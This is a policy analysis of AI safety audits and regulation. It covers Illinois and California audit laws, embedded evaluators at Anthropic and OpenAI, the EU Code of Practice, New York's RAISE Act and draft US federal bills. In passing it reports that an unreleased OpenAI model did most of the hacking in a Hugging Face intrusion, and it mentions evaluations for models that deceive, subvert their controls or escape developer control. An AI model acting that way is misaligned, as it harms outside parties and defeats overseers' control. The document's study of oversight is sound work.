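The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for a conformity audit. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's framework section, describes any material deviations and recommends improvements. That section requires a developer to describe how it reviews, before release, whether its safeguards are adequate. The auditor can therefore check that a promised review took place, but does not have to say whether its conclusion was right.

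The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real power. This goes a little beyond checking whether the company kept its promises. An auditor could report that the head of safety learned of a release only after it happened, even if the framework never promised that person a vote on it.

The phrase "generally accepted auditing standards" comes from financial auditing, where the standards cover matters such as planning the work and gathering enough evidence. Such standards set out how an auditor should check a claim about a filter, but they do not specify how good the filter should be.

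The state itself has limited access to the audit report. The developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted copy, and if they ask for the report, they still get it "with redactions". However, another clause exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected the state to have some. The Attorney General could probably obtain the full report in a lawsuit, but the redactions may hide the information that would justify filing one.

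A bad audit report doesn't oblige the developer to fix anything. Its main legal use is as evidence that the developer broke its framework. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the maximum penalties for that as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who certifies a company carelessly, and its ban on false statements covers only developers.

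### California's rules for audits that nobody has to commission

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office called SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The chaptered text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to undergo an assessment.

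The law requires California's Government Operations Agency to decide by 2028 who qualifies as an "independent verification organization" (IVO), a body with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The July 2026 draft would have created a seven-member commission to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an advanced standard for whether a company's safeguards were adequate and the level of risk was appropriate. The advanced standard would have given auditors criteria for judging adequacy. The legislature removed the commission and both kinds of standard before it passed the bill.

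A company might still pay for an audit to help defend itself in court. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor carried out an audit to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Read literally, this wording makes the audit relevant whatever it found, though a judge would presumably want to know the result.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess systems or controls that they helped to build, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a job closely connected to the subject of the audit. An earlier version barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply as soon as that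 work ends.

The registration rule covers audits of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". That would include an audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not one of whether the framework is strong enough, because California doesn't require a strong one.

Two proposals from June 2026 would have outsiders judge adequacy as well. Anthropic's proposal would have an evaluator review a developer's risk report and say publicly whether the evaluator disagreed with its overall assessment of the danger. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a discussion draft in Congress would require licensed independent verification organizations to check both compliance and adequacy twice a year.

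### METR inside Anthropic

Developers began letting outside evaluators into their offices before any law required it. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks.

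METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto them. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal advice and model architecture. Syzov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

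Three weeks later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, under terms that allowed broader redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material.

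METR's review is much better than a company's unsupported word, since an outsider has seen the evidence. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one, and a state would need the evidence itself in court.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. All four can publish, but OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information or delay publication.

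Each assessor has a separate task and its own terms:

- **Apollo Research** planned to put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)).
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful actions. It sets its own priorities within the access it has agreed with OpenAI.
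- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. It takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff and decides on its requests for more access.
- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Some of these terms greatly affect what the public will learn. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That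 restriction would cover the unreleased model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face intrusion.

Both groups can tell the public how the limits affected their work. Transluce will also list its access requests and whether OpenAI granted them. It will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Illinois could usefully have done something similar by having the full audit report sent to the Attorney General.

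NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not kept the promise, but praised its choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily.

A dispute over scope followed within three weeks. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) adds that the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. Whichever side is right, a voluntary assessor can only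 complain about such limits, whereas an Illinois auditor will have a legal right to all reasonably necessary materials and could report that the company had withheld some.

### Whether enough qualified auditors exist

The California Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations told state legislators that the AI auditing industry was "virtually non-existent". They wrote that it lacked standard procedures, rules for auditors' conduct and the resources for complex audits. They wanted certified professionals who would face consequences for misconduct.

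The objection that qualified auditors are scarce applies most to adequacy audits, which need people who understand how a model might help build a weapon or evade its developer's control. METR takes part in both the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes, which suggests that few groups have this expertise. Conformity audits need fewer of these specialists, because an experienced auditor with technical help could check whether a company ran a promised test, kept its logs and obtained a required signature.

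According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the 2028 start gives the auditing industry about a year and a half to build expertise. The Illinois law covers few developers, so there will be few audits at first. A firm deadline also gives accounting firms and research groups a reason to hire, which a voluntary system does not. AB 1405 partly addresses the business groups' complaint about conduct, although its registry could open as much as a year after the first Illinois audits.

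In their November 2026 study of SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and that government bodies verify companies' claims about risks and safeguards. They expect many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety tests before allowing its release. Some of the people involved have a stake in the recommendation, since one member of the writing group works at Transluce, another has since joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Still, the recommendation addresses a real gap, because SB 53 gives California many company documents but no right to send in an auditor.

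### Auditors who depend on the company

An auditor that reports too many problems may lose the client. Illinois bans payments that depend on the audit's result and bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still picks the auditor and can pick another the following year. The ban on financial interests may also not cover a consulting firm that owns no shares in a developer but earns fees from installing its models for customers. AB 1405 is broader and covers any "financial, business, employment, or other" relationship likely to impair independence.

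Nonprofit evaluators can be dependent in other ways. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed the social ties, and works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab employees. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms of METR's access. Those terms address the concern about a veto over publication, but not the one about revocable authority. Anthropic could presumably still end its arrangement with METR, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners.

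Evidence from pollution auditing suggests that how auditors are chosen and paid matters more than their good character. Economists led by Esther Duflo tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

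A legislature could copy most of this by having developers pay into a fund from which a state agency hires the auditors. Anthropic's June proposal mentions pooled or government funding for a similar reason. Random assignment would help less as long as only a handful of groups can do the audits, and rechecking their results requires a state agency with its own experts. Neither Illinois nor California has adopted any of these three measures.

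### Protecting secrets

An auditor may see security plans, dangerous test results and unreleased research, and every additional person with access could leak them or become a target for spies. Illinois lets a developer require auditors to work on the developer's premises and bar them from taking notes or removing documents. Embedded evaluators work in a similar way.

These precautions deal with most of the danger of a leak, but they make the audit harder to check. An auditor who cannot keep notes may be unable to defend a finding if the company disputes it in court two years later. AB 1405, by contrast, requires auditors to keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years. A law could address both concerns by requiring the auditor to seal its working papers and leave them on the company's premises, banning their destruction, and allowing the Attorney General to inspect them.

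### Whether audits only check paperwork

A company can obtain every required signature and still release a dangerous model. Discussing METR's access, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, made the related point that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

Auditors can test practices as well as read about them. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will respond to serious alerts within 30 minutes, an auditor can trigger a false alert and time the response. An auditor can also try to download model weights using an ordinary employee's account. Illinois allows tests like these but does not require them. It does require auditors to describe their methods, so a reader could at least tell a test from a review of documents.

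Outside review can also improve a company's reasoning. METR explained in May that, after criticising the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it had published an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. This was closer to an adequacy audit, since METR checked whether the evidence supported the conclusion, not just whether Anthropic had written a report.

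Annual audits can find problems too late, however good their methods are. A developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor could discover a missing safeguard 11 months after the public started using the model. A legislature could require a short conformity check before each major release, limited to the safeguards that the framework promises for that model. These checks would delay some releases, and the few qualified auditors would have to be available whenever a company was ready to launch.

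## Laws and drafts that set a standard from outside the company

An auditor can judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough only if somebody has defined what counts as good enough, and so far the company has mostly done that itself. The European Union has come closest to a legal standard set from outside the company, and New York is creating an office that could supply a small part of one. Members of Congress, California officials and AI developers all made further proposals between June and December 2026.

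### The EU's duty to reduce systemic risk

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". A systemic risk is roughly one that arises from a model's most advanced abilities and could seriously affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU. The Act does not specify how far a company must reduce these risks.

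The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, supplies a method that signatories can use to show that they comply with Article 55 until the EU adopts a formal technical standard. Breaking a promise in the Code does not automatically breach the Act, so the Commission would still have to prove that the company had failed in its legal duty. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

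Under the Safety and Security chapter, a company has to:

1. write a framework and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models
2. study at least four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation
3. define risk tiers for each of the four, based on what a model can do
4. test the model and decide whether its risks are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for error
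5. continue developing, selling or using the model only if they are
6. send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time it goes on sale

The company must also review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works or staff are not following it. It must record each change, and the reasons for it, in a changelog. California requires something similar, but no California official automatically receives the unredacted framework.

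### What the Code leaves to the company

Under the Code, a model can go on sale if its risks are "acceptable" by criteria that the company writes itself. The Code requires the company to justify those criteria but sets no maximum probability of a disaster. The company also chooses its risk tiers, the size of its safety margin and most of the attackers that its security must withstand.

The Code restricts these choices more than SB 53 does, because it requires the tiers for the four listed dangers to be measurable. The AI Office could therefore object to Tier 2 of OpenAI's legal framework, which depends on "meaningful" help for a novice, and ask what trial result would count as meaningful. SB 53 gives California's Attorney General no similar clause to cite. The Code also calls for each company to have at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, so a company has to plan beyond its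 current products.

Another phrase, "state of the art", lets the requirements rise without an amendment. If several developers adopt a better way to test for cyber ability, the AI Office can argue that the others must match it. Like SB 1047's comparison with other developers, the phrase helps little if safeguards are weak across the industry.

### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself or through outside experts, with access that can extend to the source code. If a test raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards. It can also make a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

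Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while California can collect at most $1 million for one violation of SB 53.

The Commission can also settle what a vague word means in a particular case. If a company under investigation offers specific commitments, the Commission can make them binding. Such a commitment might replace "acceptable" with a limit on how many jailbreaks succeed against a named model. A judge could enforce that limit much more easily than the security order against LabMD.

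By early December, the Commission had apparently not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model under these powers, which it had held for only four months. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Nobody outside the AI Office therefore knows how much risk it will accept. Its handling of the Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI reported to it, could give an early indication.

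### New York's new office

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, without the ban on unreasonable risk that its first version contained. Like SB 53, it mainly requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report incidents. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The main addition is an office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers in the state. Large developers must register with the office and help fund it, and it will publish annual reports. Registration has already opened, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026).

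The office can make rules to carry out the Act, a power that no California agency has under SB 53. It could use them to settle how much detail a framework needs or which changes count as material. It does not appear to have adopted any final rules yet.

A rule that set minimum safeguards would be harder to defend in court. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly considered such restrictions and failed to agree on them. A developer could use the same argument against a rule that revived the ban on unreasonable risk, since the legislature had removed that ban on purpose.

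### Three drafts in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It was more than 250 pages long, according to the Cato Institute. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that it would have restricted state AI laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought the restriction on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

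Obernolte and Trahan followed it in July with the FRONTIER Act, which covers only frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House sent the bill to committee on 23 July. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

Two more proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. None of the three current texts has become law, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that none would override stronger state laws.

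The table uses the July text for the details of the FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements for frameworks; private verifiers propose how to judge adequacy | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The government |
| Who tests models | Licensed private verifiers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
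| What triggers the main duty | Computing power, revenue and spending | Plans to release an advanced model | Plans to use a model internally or release it |
| Can the government block release? | Yes, by emergency order | Yes, because release needs approval | Yes, if the Commerce Secretary finds the model too dangerous |
| Central test | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Whether the developer has approval | Whether the model meets government safety standards |

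### The FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks

Unlike company frameworks and state laws, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines how much protection is enough. Protection is acceptable if it is "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits" of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

This test can give strange results. Suppose a model will probably bring $200 billion in benefits but might help someone kill 1,000 people. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so the loss would be about $14 billion. Because the benefits outweigh that loss, the model would pass even if the attack were certain and the developer had no safeguards.

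For a pandemic that kills 10 million people, the same method gives a loss of $140 trillion. The model would pass if the chance of that pandemic were 0.1%, an expected loss of $140 billion, and fail if it were 0.2%. Nobody can yet estimate such a probability precisely enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%. Unlike negligence law and Britain's "reasonably practicable" rule, the test also doesn't consider whether a cheap extra precaution would have made people safer.

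No developer would have to meet this standard. Under the July text, a private verifier licensed by the Commerce Department would assess each of the very largest developers against it at least every six months and recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do in response, and could apparently answer that it intended to do nothing. It could be fined for not answering, but failing to reach an acceptable level of protection is not among the listed punishable violations.

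The verifier has less leeway. It can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction. Hashim and colleagues say Trahan's revision has not added a binding standard for developers either.

The July bill also directs an Under Secretary of Commerce to set minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days, which could fix the biggest gap in SB 53. However, the bill's framework section does not mention those requirements, and the penalty in that section covers violations of "this section". A developer could argue that an inadequate framework violated the regulations but carried no fine. Adding "and meets the regulations issued under section 3" to the framework section would remove the doubt.

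The FRONTIER Act's drafting is clearly better than California's in two places. Each day of a continuing violation carries its own maximum penalty of $1 million, so 90 days without a promised safeguard could cost a company up to $90 million. The bill also expressly lets the US Attorney General ask for a court order. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that state attorneys general who opt in to receive reports could also enforce the penalty.

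The bill tells the Under Secretary to consider improvements in training efficiency when adjusting the thresholds, but only gives the power to raise them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models. The framework duty also applies only to developers with both $1 billion in AI spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would be exempt.

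### Emergency orders

Under the July bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". Read literally, the definition covers any foreseeable and material risk that exists today, so the Secretary could act even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would argue that "imminent" must mean the harm is close.

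A court might well agree with the developer, and the order would then do little to prevent attacks with biological weapons. Someone who gets a model's help today may need a year to make a weapon. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights, the last chance to prevent the attack is before release, when no attack is near. A better trigger would be that waiting would remove the government's last chance to prevent the harm.

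The bill handles other parts of the order well. The Secretary must describe the dangerous conduct "with reasonable particularity", set a timeline and state what would end the order. The order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and covers modified versions of the model, so a company could not escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary responsible for AI security but can overrule that advice.

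### Licences and limits on the speed of progress

The MONITOR Act would forbid developers from releasing an advanced model without approval. The government would not have to prove, as it usually would, that a model had crossed a threshold or that its safeguards were weak, because the model would stay off the market while its application was undecided. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

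A vague standard remains vague under a licensing system. The regulator needs a reason to grant a licence, and a company that is refused one will want to know what was missing. Telling the company that its model was not "safe" would be as uninformative as the order that told LabMD to be "reasonable".

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" and promises civil penalties and emergency powers. The draft would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That liability would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face without proof that the developer had broken its framework.

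The bill is also the first federal one to address how fast AI improves. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests models, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources that go into development. CAISI could also require them to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

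A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to check, but limiting the growth of capabilities requires an agreed measure. Anthropic's own index gave very different rates of acceleration depending on where the company divided the periods. The quoted wording also has companies "specify" the bounds. Unless CAISI can reject bounds that are too loose, a company could choose one it had no chance of reaching, the same weakness as in SB 53.

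Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it passed, but the emergency powers would start almost immediately. By comparison, OpenAI took about seven months to go from treating a model as High for cyber capability to finding one at the Critical level.

### What California's officials recommended

On 18 November 2026 California published recommendations that would replace much of the approach in SB 53. Under the plan, described in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

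Under the plan, California could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor. The plan is a considerable change from 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and it brings back a version of that bill's shutdown requirement. Four outside experts advised on it, including Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies legal and regulatory design. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

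Testing during training would cover models that are never released, which pre-release tests miss. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face, so a pre-release test would never have taken place.

*A.G. File No. 2025-034* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026) describes a proposed ballot measure that would have created a regulator, the seven-member California AI Safety Commission. The commission would have defined its own capability threshold, certified each company's protection plan every year and, in limited circumstances, delayed an increase in a model's capabilities. Fines could have reached 20% of a company's revenue from California. Executives could have owed up to $1 million per knowing violation, and some deliberate conduct would have been a felony punishable by two to six years in prison.

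The analysts expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, most of which the companies would pay. They also warned that companies might move investment out of California. The measure appears not to have reached the November 2026 ballot.

### Terms that still need definitions

Several of these proposals depend on words that a court would find no easier to apply than "adequate". The table gives examples of how a drafter might make each one testable.

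| Term | Proposal | What is unclear | One way to define it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Imminent catastrophic risk" | FRONTIER Act | Whether harm must be close in time | Delay would remove the last practical chance to prevent the harm |
| "Meaningful human oversight" | SAFE AI Act | Whether a person who approves 1,000 experiments a day is overseeing them | A named employee reviews each major training run and can stop it within a set time |
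| "Rate of growth in capabilities" | SAFE AI Act | Which test measures it, and over what period | Maximum gain per quarter on tests that CAISI chooses |
| Recursive self-improvement | California recommendations | Whether one human approval takes a project outside the cap | AI does more than a set share of the research without human review |
| Emergency | California recommendations | What evidence the state needs before a shutdown | A model has entered outside systems or escaped its developer's control |

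California's announcement describes recursive self-improvement as happening "without human input". A company could avoid that definition by having one employee click a button before each new version, so the share of the work done by AI is a better measure. But someone would have to decide how to count research done by thousands of AI agents, and the companies hold nearly all the records.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

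OpenAI and Anthropic both published federal proposals in June 2026. OpenAI's blueprint would require evaluation before release but would not let the evaluator block a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint's apparent list of duties is really a sequence with "unstated prerequisites". The blueprint's evaluations, audits and comparable reports all depend on methods that don't exist yet, so a law based on it could require a company to undergo an evaluation before anyone had developed a way to do it.

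Anthropic modelled its testing regime on aviation, where a regulator has given a vague phrase a precise meaning. American rules require that a failure capable of destroying an airliner be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets as about one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can work towards that number because they have decades of data on how parts fail. AI developers have no such data on models helping people make weapons, as the failed attempt to set a numerical floor for biology showed.

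By October Anthropic had turned its proposal into a draft bill. Politico obtained a copy, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises Politico's report. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a disaster on the scale that SB 53 covers. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. As summarised, the draft would not let the government block a model for helping somebody make nerve gas. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

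Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Anthropic defended the bill as a set of "sensible policies" it had promoted since June, but soon said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

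The criticism is fair about the trigger, because a government that must prove an imminent disaster has a harder case to make than one that can refuse a licence. But narrow emergency powers are less of a problem in a law that also sets ordinary safety standards, since the government can use those standards to act before a danger becomes urgent.

### The case for an expert regulator

In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups asked Congress to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. One practical reason to have an agency set the standards is that doing so changes what a court has to decide.

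In the imagined hearing in the LabMD case, the judge could not choose between two equally qualified experts. But when an agency has already weighed the evidence and made a decision, a court usually asks only whether the agency considered the important points and explained itself reasonably. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court held that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". That case concerned nuclear waste, but evidence on AI capabilities would fit the description well.

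An agency would have less freedom over the meaning of the statute itself. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), federal judges decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means. The Court said Congress can still give an agency discretion, for example by telling it to define a term. A drafter who wants the regulator to decide what counts as an "adequate" safeguard should therefore say so in the text.

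### Four objections

Critics of delegation fear that the regulator will come to serve the industry. In aviation, for example, the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would react quickly if a flight-control system misfired, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A precise safety target did not help when the regulator relied on the company's assumptions. Frontier AI is more exposed to this problem because few people outside the companies understand the models. Conflict-of-interest rules and government evaluators who can run their own tests reduce the danger.

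Rules can also go out of date before they take effect. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, studied 16 federal rules and found that they took about four years on average to make. The FRONTIER Act's 180 days would be very fast by comparison. An agency that can change a test by publishing a new protocol will keep up better than one that must write a new regulation each time, although companies still need enough notice to comply.

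A regulator's expertise depends partly on its budget. A commission with tens of millions of dollars a year would have trouble hiring people Anthropic or OpenAI also wanted. Fees paid by developers could support a much larger budget. New York and the ballot measure both use fees, though whether New York's office can afford specialists will depend on the size of the assessment.

One objection to such laws is that they favour incumbents, because large companies can absorb the cost of compliance and small rivals can't. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, offers some evidence for this. Economists found that just after it took effect, websites used fewer outside technology suppliers and the market among those suppliers became about 17% more concentrated. The FRONTIER Act largely avoids the problem by limiting its adequacy assessments to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at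 least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Requiring a licence for every advanced model would be harder on newcomers, which might run out of money while waiting for approval.

### The case for disclosure first

Supporters of mandated transparency would postpone most of these choices so officials can gather evidence from companies' disclosures before committing to a standard. An industry critic of the June federal draft complained in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* about an "aggressive auditing regime".

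The best argument for waiting to set a numerical risk limit is that nobody yet knows what it should be. A regulator that had to set a maximum risk for biological misuse in 2027 would be guessing. A limit that was too low could keep useful models from researchers, and companies could cite one that was too high as official proof that their models were safe.

But disclosure gives the state no power to act on what it learns. A developer could publish an honest report that its model helps novices make weapons and release the model the same day without breaking any disclosure rule. Companies would also still control the evidence meant to show when regulation is ready. The argument for waiting is therefore much stronger for numerical limits than for powers to run tests, define reporting terms or stop a release in an emergency, which don't require agreement on an acceptable level of risk.

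A legislature that chooses to wait can also set a deadline. In 1984 Congress told the US Environmental Protection Agency to write treatment standards for hazardous waste, and barred companies from burying the waste on land if the agency missed its final deadline. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished. An AI law could similarly give a regulator two years to define adequate safeguards against biological misuse. If the regulator failed to do so, no developer could release a model above the capability threshold without individual approval.
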